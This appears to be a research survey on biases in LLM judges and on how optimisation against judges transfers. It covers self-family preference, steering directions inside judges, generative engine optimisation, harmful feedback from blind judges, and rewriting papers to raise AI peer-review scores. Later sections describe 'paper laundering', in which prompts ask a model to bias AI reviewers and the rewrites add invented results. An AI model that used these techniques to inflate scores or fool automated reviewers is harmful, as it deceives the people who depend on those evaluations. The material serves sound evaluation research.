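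Different judges may reward the same properties partly because they favour familiar text. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from all four. An answer received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in its own family than from the others, and controlling for human verdicts did not reduce the effect. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to it, with each token given about twice the probability on average. Controlling for this predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. This is only an association, because predictable text may also have content or structure that the judge prefers for other reasons.

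A judge's preference for related models is mostly judge-specific error, since each judge favours different models. It becomes shared error if the judges are related to the same model. For example, if many judges were trained on GPT-4o's answers, they might all favour its style. Neither study traces judges' preferences to such a common source.

Excluding related judges may therefore have little effect on a panel's shared error. In *CoEval* (2026), dropping every judge from the same vendor as the graded model changed no rankings and moved scores by at most 0.016. But a model trained on one judge's labels may also learn quirks that other judges don't share. In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026), a ranking model trained on one judge's labels did worse with an independent judge than a second model that had learned from the first.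 The paper suggests this was because the first model had learned its judge's quirks.

### A different kind of judge

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether judges that work differently make different mistakes. They compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgments that had human labels. The decision models give a probability for each permitted answer to a criterion, without writing any reasoning or explanation.

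The test cases were a decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The expected rates are high because they allow for each LLM judge's general tendencies, such as scoring too low on a particular criterion. Using more expensive LLM judges or asking for more reasoning did not change the overall pattern.

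The decision models may be less independent than their design suggests. The Decider is a fine-tuned Qwen language model, and its training code uses labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is closely related to the OpenAI judge in the comparison. TypeSafe, the company behind Jev, has not disclosed the model's training data.

The instructions and human labels could also account for some of the shared errors. All the judges read the same criteria, but the people who labelled the texts may have followed conventions that the criteria didn't mention. On essays by language learners, for example, people gave one of the top two levels in 36% of cases, while Jev and the LLM judges each did so in at most 4.2%. Among texts rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on texts the raters disagreed about. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that their data can't separate these causes from shared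 training.

### What a judge can check

If judges fall back on appearance when they can't check the content, giving them something to check should help. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, a reference answer raised judges' average accuracy from 55% to 82% on long solutions with a definite result. But on the 640 research reports, reference material raised agreement with experts only from 41.8% to 42.1%. A report has no single correct result to compare against, so the judge still has to decide what matters.

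Preference leakage was also weakest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger for writing and programming. Style may have more influence when the judge has no clear answer to look for.

A judge's knowledge also limits what it can check. One question in the long-form benchmark asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a communication method that Anthropic had recently released. The response mainly described an older streaming feature. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and gave the response 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

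But limited information doesn't explain every error, such as the judges' failure to penalise citation numbers that don't match the reference list.

### Inside the judges

Researchers can also look for the source of a bias inside a model. Each layer of a language model represents the text being processed as a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared these activations for answers with and without added cues that left the factual content unchanged, such as a "citation needed" tag or a note that most reviewers disliked the answer. For each cue, they found a direction $v$ in which the activations tended to move when the cue was added, most clearly in the middle and later layers.

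To test whether these directions affect scores, they changed the activations in one layer while the judge was grading:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Adding the direction to an answer without the cue made the judge score it as if the cue were present, and subtracting it from an answer with the cue brought the score back towards its original value.

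In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the internal direction for missing citations shifted scores by 1.62 points on a 1–10 scale, while a random direction of the same size shifted them by 0.21. Directions for other cues shifted scores by 0.71 points on average, so the biases appear to share part of their internal mechanism. In answers with the missing-citation cue, subtracting its direction removed 62% of the cue's effect on scores. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) also reports using internal directions to switch off position and length bias in open-weight judges.

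The directions were partly shared across models. After the researchers aligned the activations of Llama, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, directions for the same cue had cosine similarities of 0.47 to 0.62, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The detailed intervention results come from Llama, so they are weaker evidence about the other two models.

The effect of cues on scores was more general. Across seven judges, negative cues lowered scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points on average, while positive cues raised them by at most 0.24. Llama showed the same imbalance with citations, as adding a plausible-looking citation raised its average score by only 0.02 points, but marking claims as uncited lowered it by 0.79. Some of these reductions may be reasonable, however, because a judge has some reason to lower an answer's score if most reviewers found it unhelpful.

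These experiments show how a cue can change a score, but not how the judge came to react to it. Any of pretraining text, human preferences or another model's answers could have taught the judge to shift its scores in the same direction.

### Separating the explanations

Some of these explanations can be tested separately. Quality isn't the cause if an edit raises the score without improving the text, as adding an invented citation does. Changing only the instructions tests the effect of the prompt, and giving the judge a reference answer tests the effect of limited information. The evidence on varied sources is still only an association, so quality may explain that preference.

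The effect of human preference data is much harder to separate from that of other shared training. Developers rarely disclose their models' training data, and preference data can include verdicts by LLM judges as well as people. Controlled training has only partly solved this problem. Many of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models shared a preference for lists, which suggests that it came from their common preference data. But the models' pretraining runs differed only in their random seeds, so the pretraining text could also have contributed.

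A better test would train copies of one base model on different preference data. Researchers could then have the base model and every copy judge the same answers with and without a property such as headings. A preference already present in the base model would point to pretraining, while one that appeared only in some copies would point to their preference data.

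## Optimising prompts and rewriting rules against a judge

An optimiser can find properties that judges reward, such as coverage, without being given them in advance, by trying many changes and keeping those that raise the score. When it optimises a prompt or a list of rewriting rules against one judge, people can read the result and test it on another.

### Optimising a prompt for law exams

The law exam experiment by Elganayni and colleagues tested transfer in both directions between two judges, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3-32B was more lenient, scoring the baseline answers 1.3 to 6.4 points higher. The starting prompt, modelled on how law students approach exam questions, told the model to write in exam style, assume Swiss law and cite exact provisions. In each round, the model answered questions, the judge criticised the answers, the model revised the prompt, and the judge's scores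 on other questions determined which version was kept. The model answered every question four times to reduce the effect of chance.

The judge therefore influenced the prompt twice, through its feedback and through the selection. After the last round, the researchers tested the final prompts on 2,541 new questions. They ran the procedure once for each combination of four models and two training judges, with these gains over the starting prompt:

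| Model answering the questions | Trained on Qwen3-32B: gain with Qwen3-32B | Trained on Qwen3-32B: gain with DeepSeek-V3 | Trained on DeepSeek-V3: gain with DeepSeek-V3 | Trained on DeepSeek-V3: gain with Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |

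Every prompt also raised the held-out judge's score. For all four models, this gain was larger when the lenient judge was used for training, most clearly for Qwen3-235B (12.06 points versus 5.77).

Elganayni and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the judges' feedback. DeepSeek-V3's feedback was mostly about things the answers shouldn't have included, so the prompts filled up with prohibitions, some of them fitted to particular exam questions. One prohibition is against moving from a specific article of the criminal code to two others. Qwen3-32B's feedback was mostly about omissions, which led to flexible outlines. The prompt written for gpt-oss-20b using this feedback first sorts questions into Swiss law, comparative law, and history or philosophy, then gives a structure for each. An outline like this can help with any exam question, whichever judge grades it.

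The prompts fit this account only partly. The prompt produced from DeepSeek-V3's feedback for gpt-oss-120b also sorts questions by type and sets out a four-part answer. About 68% of its gain transferred, compared with 60% for the same model's prompt from the lenient judge. The lenient judge's prompt for Qwen3-235B, which had the largest held-out gain, tells the model to avoid unnecessary elaboration. Giving a prompt a general structure may matter more for transfer than using a lenient judge.

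### Other explanations for the asymmetry

The two judges' gains start from different baselines. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out that changing the judge can change a score even if the answers stay the same. For Qwen3-235B, the baseline was 56.6 with DeepSeek-V3 and 63.0 with Qwen3-32B, but the two transferred prompts scored almost the same, 68.7 and 68.8. The gains of 12.06 and 5.77 therefore differ by almost exactly as much as the baselines do. Across the four models, the gains also differ more where the baselines are further apart.

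Comparing both prompts with the same judge avoids this problem. When DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers, the prompts trained on Qwen3-32B beat those trained on DeepSeek-V3 for three of the four models, by 6.1, 3.8 and 0.7 points, and lost by 0.8 points for gpt-oss-120b. Only the 6.1- and 3.8-point differences are too large to be sampling error. When Qwen3-32B graded, the prompts trained on it won for all four models. So the baselines exaggerate the asymmetry, but they don't explain why prompts trained on Qwen3-32B sometimes scored higher even when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge.

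Luck in the search might explain the difference. Each prompt comes from a single run that kept only one candidate per round, and the reported standard errors cover the sampling of test questions but not the search. If DeepSeek-V3's run for Qwen3-235B happened to go badly, a second run could remove much of the difference. The lenient and strict judges also differ in developer and size, so comparing them can't show that leniency is the cause. Several runs with the same judge, told to grade leniently in some and strictly in others, would be a better test.

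Optimising against an ensemble of judges brought little improvement. The ensemble gave each answer the lowest score from any of its judges, and Elganayni and colleagues tried it with only one model, Qwen3-32B. The resulting prompt raised the ensemble's score by 0.79 points and the score from Qwen3-32B as judge by 0.99, but lowered the score from DeepSeek-V3 by 0.78. The researchers suggest that the judges' criticisms conflicted, since one objected to omissions and the other to additions. This was a single run on the model that gained least from either judge alone, so it is weak evidence against using several judges.

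### Whether the legal answers improved

Elganayni and colleagues checked the quality of the answers to the ten questions with the largest score gains by reading them. The original answers were weak, and the new ones restated the facts, identified the relevant provisions and worked through them in order, much as law schools in the German tradition teach. In one case, the starting prompt had limited the model's choice of law, which kept it from reaching the right answer. At least some of the gain therefore seems real, though part of it may come from removing unhelpful instructions.

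But improvement is easiest to find in the questions with the largest gains, so they are weak evidence about a typical question. All the improved answers were also longer, and many judges reward added content more than human readers do. If lawyers graded randomly chosen answers from before and after optimisation, without knowing which were which, their grades would separate better legal reasoning from a shared preference for fuller answers.

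There is some evidence that judges can grade these exams well. *LEXam* (2025), the benchmark that supplied the questions, compared an ensemble of LLM judges with three legal experts on 50 answers. It left out each expert in turn and compared that expert's score and the ensemble's with the average of the other two experts' scores. The ensemble's score was closer to that average on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. However, that test used ordinary answers, and a prompt optimised against a judge may produce answers that the judge grades less reliably, as happened with the reward models Gao and colleagues studied.

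Outside law, *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) tested whether one optimisation method's advantage over another holds when the judge changes. Both methods used Llama 3.3 as the judge during optimisation. Judges from other model families then rescored the stored outputs of ten prompts from each method. The method that scored higher with Llama (4.68 against 4.50) also scored higher with every other judge. The judges had reference answers, which should limit the influence of style. But the test compared only optimised prompts, so it doesn't measure how much of either method's gain over an ordinary prompt would transfer to other judges.

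Improving the judge's prompt is another possible remedy, but it can lead to the same overfitting. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of adjusting a judge of code quality, tested on 54 repositories with expert labels. Four rounds of refining the rubric's content brought no progress, and the adjustments fitted the ten tuning cases better than they fitted human judgment in general. The only improvement came from making the judge write its reasoning before its score.

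Adversarial studies, which search for ways to mislead judges, differ on how well their methods transfer from one judge to another. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports gains with judges not used in training. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang and colleagues found that transfer was low and depended strongly on its direction.

### Learning rules from search engines

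A larger collection of learned preferences comes from generative search engines, such as Google's AI Overviews, which retrieve web pages and have a language model write an answer that cites them. Rewriting pages to get them cited is called generative engine optimisation.

*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoGEO, a method that learns an engine's preferences and turns them into rewriting rules. The experiments used simplified engines built on small Gemini, GPT and Claude models, each given a question and five web pages. The paper measures a page's visibility by how many words of the answer cite it and how early those words appear.

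For each question, AutoGEO picks the two pages with the largest difference in visibility. A language model explains why the engine probably gave one page more visibility, and a second step reduces the explanation to short general statements. The third step merges similar statements from thousands of questions, in batches because they don't all fit into one prompt. The last step removes anything tied to a particular question. The result is a list of rules, such as stating the main conclusion first or supporting claims with specific data.

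The rules for the three engines were very similar. Wu and colleagues labelled them by hand with 20 keywords, of which 15 applied to all three engines. These included comprehensive coverage, cited sources, logical structure, a neutral tone and factual accuracy. Gemini and GPT shared 15 of the 19 keywords that applied to at least one of them (79%), and Claude shared 16 of 19 with each of them (84%).

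This agreement may overstate how alike the engines are. Gemini models carried out all four steps, so the rules partly reflect the reasons Gemini models tend to give for one page beating another. The prompt for the first step also suggested reasons, including completeness, structure, accuracy and conciseness, and all of these then appeared among the rules. Each explanation of why one page beat another is only a hypothesis until someone changes the property it names and measures the result.

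The subject of the questions affected the rules more than the engine did. With Gemini as the engine, rules from two sets of general questions overlapped by 88%, but rules from shopping questions overlapped with those two sets by only 35% and 40%. All three sets included rules about comprehensive coverage, cited sources, accuracy and clear structure. The shopping set also had rules about giving details such as model numbers and backing recommendations with pros and cons. Some of the drop comes from how the rules were labelled. A rule about actionable information had one keyword in the shopping set and another in the research set, so it didn't count as shared.

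Wu and colleagues then had a language model use the rules to rewrite one of the five pages. On research questions, the rewritten page's visibility rose from 20.2% to 43.8% with Gemini, from 19.5% to 35.5% with GPT and from 20.2% to 30.5% with Claude. The best hand-written strategy, which made the text more fluent, reached 27.8% with Gemini.

Rewriting pages for GPT and Claude with Gemini's rules still made them more visible than the originals, but by less than each engine's own rules did. Part of the gain is therefore general and part is specific to the engine. *From Experience to Skill* (2026) similarly found that modelling each engine's preferences added to the gains from reusable editing strategies.

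The general part may not come from the rules. The rewriting prompt allowed any other helpful technique, and each rule raised visibility when used alone. This could mean that all the rules capture real preferences, or that a capable model's rewrite raises visibility whichever rule it follows. Comparing these results with rewrites from the same prompt without the rules would show how much the rules add.

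### Visibility and rank as measures of quality

A judge assesses the whole text, whereas a search engine looks for passages that help it answer a question. The engine may therefore cite a mediocre page heavily because its facts are easy to extract. A judge can also give every text a high score, but visibility is a share of one answer, so a page can gain only if the others lose. If the owners of all five pages used the same rules, their average share would still be about 20%.

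Wu and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to assess the accuracy, citations, clarity and insight of the engines' answers. They conclude that quality held up, and most measures changed little. But the share of Claude's citations that were correct fell from 96.5% to 85.0% on research questions and from 83.5% to 78.8% on one set of general questions, though it rose on shopping questions. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should measure visibility and performance on the user's task separately, and notes that methods with more freedom to edit a page can look like better optimisers than they are.

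Ranking products is closer to judging, because the model has to compare complete descriptions. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) had five models rank ten Amazon listings for each shopping request, before and after a model rewrote one listing. The effect varied widely between rankers. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved a product up by 1.12 places on average when Llama 4 Maverick ranked the listings, but down by 0.20 when GPT-5 did. GPT-5's rewrites helped with all five rankers, while GPT-4o-mini's helped with none.

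Common advice about how to get models to rank text higher was unreliable. Bagga and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 fifteen hand-written strategies for rewriting product descriptions, such as using an authoritative tone or technical vocabulary. Eleven did worse than just asking it to make the description rank higher, and the best of the other four raised products by only 0.14 places on average. Longer descriptions didn't rank noticeably better.

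Automatic prompt optimisation did much better than any of these strategies. After each batch of requests, a language model compared the results for several rankers and revised the prompt to improve the worst result without harming the best. By contrast, the disappointing ensemble in the law experiment reported only the lowest of its judges' scores, without showing which judge had given it. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but seeing each judge's result separately may make it easier to find changes that work for all of them.

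Prompts that started from different strategies also converged on a similar strategy, which Bagga and colleagues interpret as a shared way of improving rank across engines. But the same kind of optimiser revised all the prompts, so its biases could have made them more alike.

Edits to structure also worked well in *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026), which rewrote texts about political parties. They significantly raised the parties' visibility in all nine combinations of engine and measure, compared with seven for edits to argumentation, six for evidence and two for style. A party can become more prominent in an answer without the text about it becoming more accurate.

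### Revising on feedback from a poorly informed judge

In all these experiments, the optimiser learned from some measure of success. Many systems instead have a judge criticise an answer and then revise it directly. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested what happens when the judge can't see the material the answer has to respect.

The main test used instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, wrote 1,080 responses covering 1,664 requirements. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, then criticised each response, and the original model revised it. The judge received only the response in the "blind" condition and also received the instruction in the "informed" condition. In a third condition, the writer was only told to revise, and in a fourth, it received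 a correct list of the failed requirements from the checking program. The program, not a judge, assessed the revised responses.

Kumar and colleagues ran similar tests on factual questions, where the blind judge saw the question but not the supporting information, and on arithmetic problems, where it saw the solution but not the problem. For those two tasks, the program's report said only that the answer was wrong. The table shows the share of requirements met or answers correct after one revision:

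| Condition | Instructions | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback from the blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Feedback from the informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report from the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

After revision with the blind judge's feedback, the responses followed instructions less well than before, and much less well than after revision without feedback. The writers could still see the instruction while revising. When told to revise without feedback, they fixed 98 failed requirements and broke 56 that they had met. With the blind judge's feedback, they fixed 90 and broke 331. In 185 of those 331 cases, the judge had wrongly complained about the requirement itself. The other 146 were side effects of edits made for other reasons.

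Repeating the process made the responses worse. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. Acting only on the judge's most serious complaint reduced the one-round loss from 10.1 points to 3.8. The loop kept every revision, whereas the law experiment kept an edited prompt only if its average score was the best so far. Such a selection step can reject harmful edits, but only if the judge scores them lower.

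The other two tasks show that the harm doesn't always come from the feedback. On factual questions, the blind judge did about as badly as a bare request to revise. On arithmetic, that request did by far the most harm, turning 69 of 265 correct solutions into wrong ones. The blind judge's loss of about four points was barely distinguishable from zero. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a writer can check a response against its instruction, but has nothing new to consult about a finished calculation. It may then change a correct answer when asked to revise.

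A judge that sees only the response is an extreme case. A more realistic test also showed the judge the user's request, but removed the requirements on format, length and wording, as if they were in a separate system prompt. The judge's feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8.0 points, and two repetitions gave almost the same result.

A different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, did similar damage when blind, lowering results by 9.2 points on instructions, 7.3 on factual questions and 3.7 on arithmetic. When informed, it improved all three, by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points. The informed Gemini judge had gained only 1.3 points on factual questions and lost 2.0 on arithmetic, both within the margin of error. Access to the right material therefore does not always make a judge's feedback useful. Much also depends on how many of its complaints are correct, since each false one can lead the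 writer to spoil something that was right.

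## What rewriting gains in automated peer review

Researchers have measured the effects of rewriting most closely in automated peer review. A rewrite can change a scientific paper's wording without changing its methods or results, and human reviewers have often scored the same paper, which gives an outside measure of its quality. The rewriters in the most controlled experiments had no access to scores, unlike the prompt optimiser in the law exam experiment.

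### Six ways to present the same paper

Li and colleagues selected their 120 ICLR 2026 submissions by taking 20 from each of six bands of human rating, and removed anything that identified the authors. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper in 12 ways. Each rewrite changed one of six aspects of presentation in one of two directions.

Rewriting a paper in both directions separates the effect of the framing from the effect of being rewritten by a language model. If reviewers gave higher scores only because of the model's prose, both versions' scores would rise equally.

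Five models reviewed the originals and the 2,880 rewrites: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each gave every paper an overall rating of up to 10, once with a standard prompt and once with a strict one. The table shows the change from the original paper's rating, averaged across both rewriters, all five reviewers and both prompts.

| Aspect (positive direction / negative direction) | Positive | Negative | Gap |
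|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing (more / less emphasis on reported comparisons) | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty stance (assertive / cautious) | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Scope (broader / narrower, within what the results support) | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contributions (signposted / woven into the narrative) | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical register (more formal / plainer) | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
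| Vocabulary and syntax (more sophisticated / simpler) | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Evidence framing and novelty stance affected scores most, and vocabulary hardly affected them. For each of the top three aspects, the positive version outscored the negative one on more than 100 of the 120 papers. Signposting the contributions raised scores as much as assertive claims of novelty did, but weaving the contributions into the narrative also raised scores slightly, so the choice between signposting and weaving mattered much less than the choice of novelty stance.

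For novelty and scope, cautious wording lowered scores about twice as much as bold wording raised them. An author who already writes confidently therefore has little to gain from rewriting, while one who describes a result as narrowly as the evidence allows may lose about a third of a point. The average change across all 12 kinds of rewrite was close to zero, so having a language model rewrite a paper does not in itself raise its score.

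### What carries over from one reviewer to another

The reviewers mostly agreed on which of two opposite versions was better, but not on whether the better version beat the original. When Opus 4.8 emphasised the evidence more, ratings under the standard prompt rose by 0.67 points with GPT-5 mini, 0.53 with Qwen, 0.23 with Gemini and 0.22 with GPT-5.5, but fell by 0.04 with Sonnet 5.

Sonnet 5 scored GPT-5.5's rewrites even more harshly. Under the standard prompt, it rated all 12 kinds below the originals on average, including those meant to please. Its scores still followed the general preference on evidence framing, falling less for rewrites that gave the evidence more emphasis (0.31 points) than for those that gave it less (0.44). Reviewers seem to share the direction of this preference but differ in how they react to rewritten text.

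The strict prompt required concrete evidence for a high rating and instructed the reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. It lowered the average rating of the rewrites from 6.30 to 4.93 but didn't make the reviewers less sensitive to framing. The gain from emphasising evidence grew from 0.20 points (95% interval 0.13 to 0.28) to 0.38 (0.29 to 0.47), and the gain from assertive claims of novelty grew from 0.13 to 0.24. The gain from broader scope shrank slightly, from 0.15 to 0.12.

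The gain for a single paper is nearly unpredictable. Papers ranked in much the same order under both prompts (correlation 0.86), but a paper's average gain under one prompt barely predicted its gain under the other (correlation 0.08). Most manuscripts got only one review from each model under each prompt, so chance probably accounts for a large part of any one paper's change in score.

### Why low scores rise and high scores fall

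Li and colleagues also sorted the papers by the rating that each AI reviewer had given the original. Under the standard prompt, emphasising the evidence raised ratings that started between 1 and 3 by an average of 1.05 points, and lowered those that started between 8 and 10 by 0.19. These changes do not necessarily mean that rewriting helps weak papers and harms strong ones.

Some of this pattern would appear even if rewriting did nothing. A rating is partly luck, and a paper with a very low rating has probably been unlucky, so its next rating will tend to be higher. This is regression to the mean. If $\mu$ is the average rating, $r$ is the correlation between two ratings of the same unchanged paper, and the ratings are roughly normal, a paper first rated $s_1$ should change on a second reading by

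$$\mathbb{E}[s_2 - s_1 \mid s_1] = (1-r)(\mu - s_1)$$

Suppose $\mu$ is 6.3 and $r$ is 0.8. A paper first rated 3 would gain 0.66 points from a second reading, and one first rated 9 would lose 0.54. The limits of the scale add to this effect, since a paper rated 10 can't rise.

The data fit this account well. Papers that GPT-5.5 had first rated between 1 and 3 gained 0.58 points when GPT-5.5 made their novelty claims bolder, and 0.50 when it made them more cautious. Sorting papers by human ratings, which don't contain the random error in the AI ratings, removes most of the pattern. For rewrites that applied all six positive changes at once, the average change ran from +1.42 for papers with the lowest AI ratings to −0.88 for those with the highest. When papers were grouped by human rating, it ran only from +0.28 to +0.10 across the groups with enough papers to judge.

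Regression to the mean doesn't explain the effects of framing, however. The average over all papers includes those first scored too high by chance and those scored too low, and a comparison between two opposite rewrites uses the same original for both. Among papers that GPT-5 mini first rated between 8 and 10, scores fell by 0.77 points when GPT-5.5 made the novelty claims bolder and by 1.81 when it made them more cautious.

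### More changes, more passes and more feedback

When Opus 4.8 made all six positive changes in one rewrite, scores rose by 0.29 points under the standard prompt and 0.46 under the strict one, and every reviewer's average rose. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the gains were 0.02 and 0.05, slightly less than its positive rewrites gained on average when they changed one aspect at a time.

Repeating the combined rewrite brought diminishing returns. A second pass by Opus 4.8 raised the total gain to 0.41 points under the standard prompt and 0.62 under the strict one, and a third added little. Three passes by GPT-5.5 gained only 0.08 and 0.15 points, respectively. Some reviewers' ratings stopped rising or fell in the later rounds.

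Feedback didn't reliably help either. In this variant, the rewriter produced the combined rewrite, reviewed it, and revised it to address its own review. Opus 4.8's papers gained 0.40 and 0.56 points, more than after one pass but no more than after two passes without review. The comparison is slightly inexact because the two procedures started from separately generated first drafts.

The results for GPT-5.5 are more surprising because it was also one of the five reviewers. It wrote the feedback, revised the papers to satisfy it, and then rated the revised papers slightly below the originals under both prompts (by 0.07 and 0.03 points). A model's criticism of a paper may therefore be a poor guide to what would raise that model's rating. The instructions may have contributed to the lower ratings, since they required the rewriter to tone down anything criticised as overstated in the review,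 and bolder claims were among the things that raised ratings.

### Larger gains when the content can change

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) report a larger average gain, 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. They gave a model the full text of 60 random ICLR 2026 papers, each with an AI review and its score. The model rewrote each paper in a single pass for about 25 cents. The increase was statistically significant in nearly all of the 24 conditions, which combined four prompts, two rewriters (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (those two and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

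They call the procedure "paper laundering" and describe the rewrites as cosmetic, but they prompted the model to address every weakness, aim for a score of 10 and add missing comparisons or methodological details. In one prompt, they also asked for wording that would subtly bias an AI reviewer.

Baumann and colleagues read five of the papers that had gained at least one point. Most changes were stylistic, but the rewriting had added a section of invented accuracy figures to one paper and a new theorem without a proof to another. The 0.45 points therefore measure what an author can gain by having a model rewrite a paper and not checking the result, rather than the gain from a rewrite that preserves content. The unchecked rewrite may be the more realistic case.

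Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, tried to ensure that edits stayed cosmetic. They used 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main language-processing conferences, which rates papers from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper, chose one type of edit from a fixed list, such as clarifying or restructuring, and made the edit. The same model then checked, in a separate call, that the edit was of a permitted type. The cycle ran ten times.

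They also had the model review unedited papers repeatedly, which shows how much ratings move by chance:

| Editing rule | Rating rose | Unchanged | Rating fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, only new reviews | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Prompt adapted from Baumann and colleagues | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Fabrication allowed | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Ratings rose for 36% of papers after cosmetic edits, but 27% would have risen without them. The edits still had a real effect, because they also reduced the share of papers whose ratings fell. The effect was small (0.20 standard deviations), and it was larger for papers the conference had rejected after human review (0.32) than for accepted ones (0.13).

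The adapted prompt had no significant effect by the study's strict standard. Hatzel and colleagues had removed the instructions that could lead to substantive changes, so the result doesn't contradict the original finding. It is consistent with added material producing part of the 0.45-point gain. But allowing the editor to fabricate didn't raise scores more than cosmetic editing did. The editor almost always described new experiments and rarely altered figures or invented evidence. The researchers suggest that the model's safeguards limited what it fabricated or that the additions made the papers inconsistent.

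The three experiments differ in several other ways that affect the size of the gain:

| | What the rewriter received | What it could change | Who rated the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, all six changes | The paper | Presentation throughout the paper | Five models | +0.38 points with Opus 4.8, +0.03 with GPT-5.5 |
| Baumann and colleagues | The paper, a review and its score | Almost anything in the main text | Three models | +0.45 points |
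| Hatzel and colleagues, cosmetic edits | The paper and a new review each round | One permitted edit per round | The model that made the edits | 36% rose, 22% fell |

GPT-5.4 was the more effective rewriter in Baumann and colleagues' study, but its successor, GPT-5.5, barely raised scores when Li and colleagues told it to preserve the content. A plausible reason is that GPT-5.4 was free to add content, though the papers, prompts and reviewers also differed. A direct test would have one model rewrite the same papers with and without permission to add content.

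Li and colleagues also did not fully protect the papers' content from changes, because their automatic checks covered only structural elements such as citation keys, labels, equations and the bibliography. A rewrite that turned a small advantage into a "substantial" one would have passed these checks. If that happened often, some texts became less accurate as their ratings rose. But some rewrites may have improved a paper by making a real result easier to find.

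### Confident wording and hedging

In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at confidence, with stronger checks on content. They used 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 wrote four versions of each paper: one more confident, one less confident, one with features typical of native English writing, and one with features typical of non-native writing. All the versions were grammatical, and six models reviewed them.

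Every reviewer gave the higher rating to the confident version more often than to the cautious one, from 1.3 times as often (Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 7 times as often (Claude Sonnet 4.6). For native-style wording, the ratios were between 0.9 and 1.3, and none differed significantly from an even split. Li and colleagues likewise found that vocabulary and syntax had a tiny effect.

A lack of effect could also mean that the native and non-native versions were too similar to tell apart. To check, the researchers told three of the reviewers to put substantial weight on linguistic style. These reviewers then preferred the native-style version by ratios ranging from 2.2 to 6.8, so they could detect the difference, but it barely influenced their ratings without that instruction.

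The confidence result is mostly a penalty for caution. All six reviewers rated the cautious versions significantly below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly above the originals. This is partly because the cautious versions were much further from normal academic prose, with 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. In follow-up tests with three reviewers, adding hedges to confident versions lowered every reviewer's ratings, while removing emphatic words had a smaller effect.

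Whether the penalty is an error depends on what a hedge means. A reviewer could reasonably read "may improve accuracy" as a weaker claim than "improves accuracy". On an automatic measure of factual consistency with the originals, where the maximum is 1, the confident versions scored 0.97 and the cautious versions 0.90. Removing the hedging and emphatic expressions from the cautious versions raised their score to 0.94, so the hedges caused part of the difference. However, every version of the paper contained the same evidence, and a reviewer who assessed that evidence would have little reason to rely on how sure the authors sounded.

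Hedging doesn't always lower a rating. In Baumann and colleagues' study, the rewrites that gained 0.45 points added 78% more hedging words than they removed. They also added new material and 45% more emphatic words than they removed, and these changes may have outweighed the hedges. Some hedges may also have answered a reviewer's complaint about overclaiming.

### Wrong numbers barely lower the score

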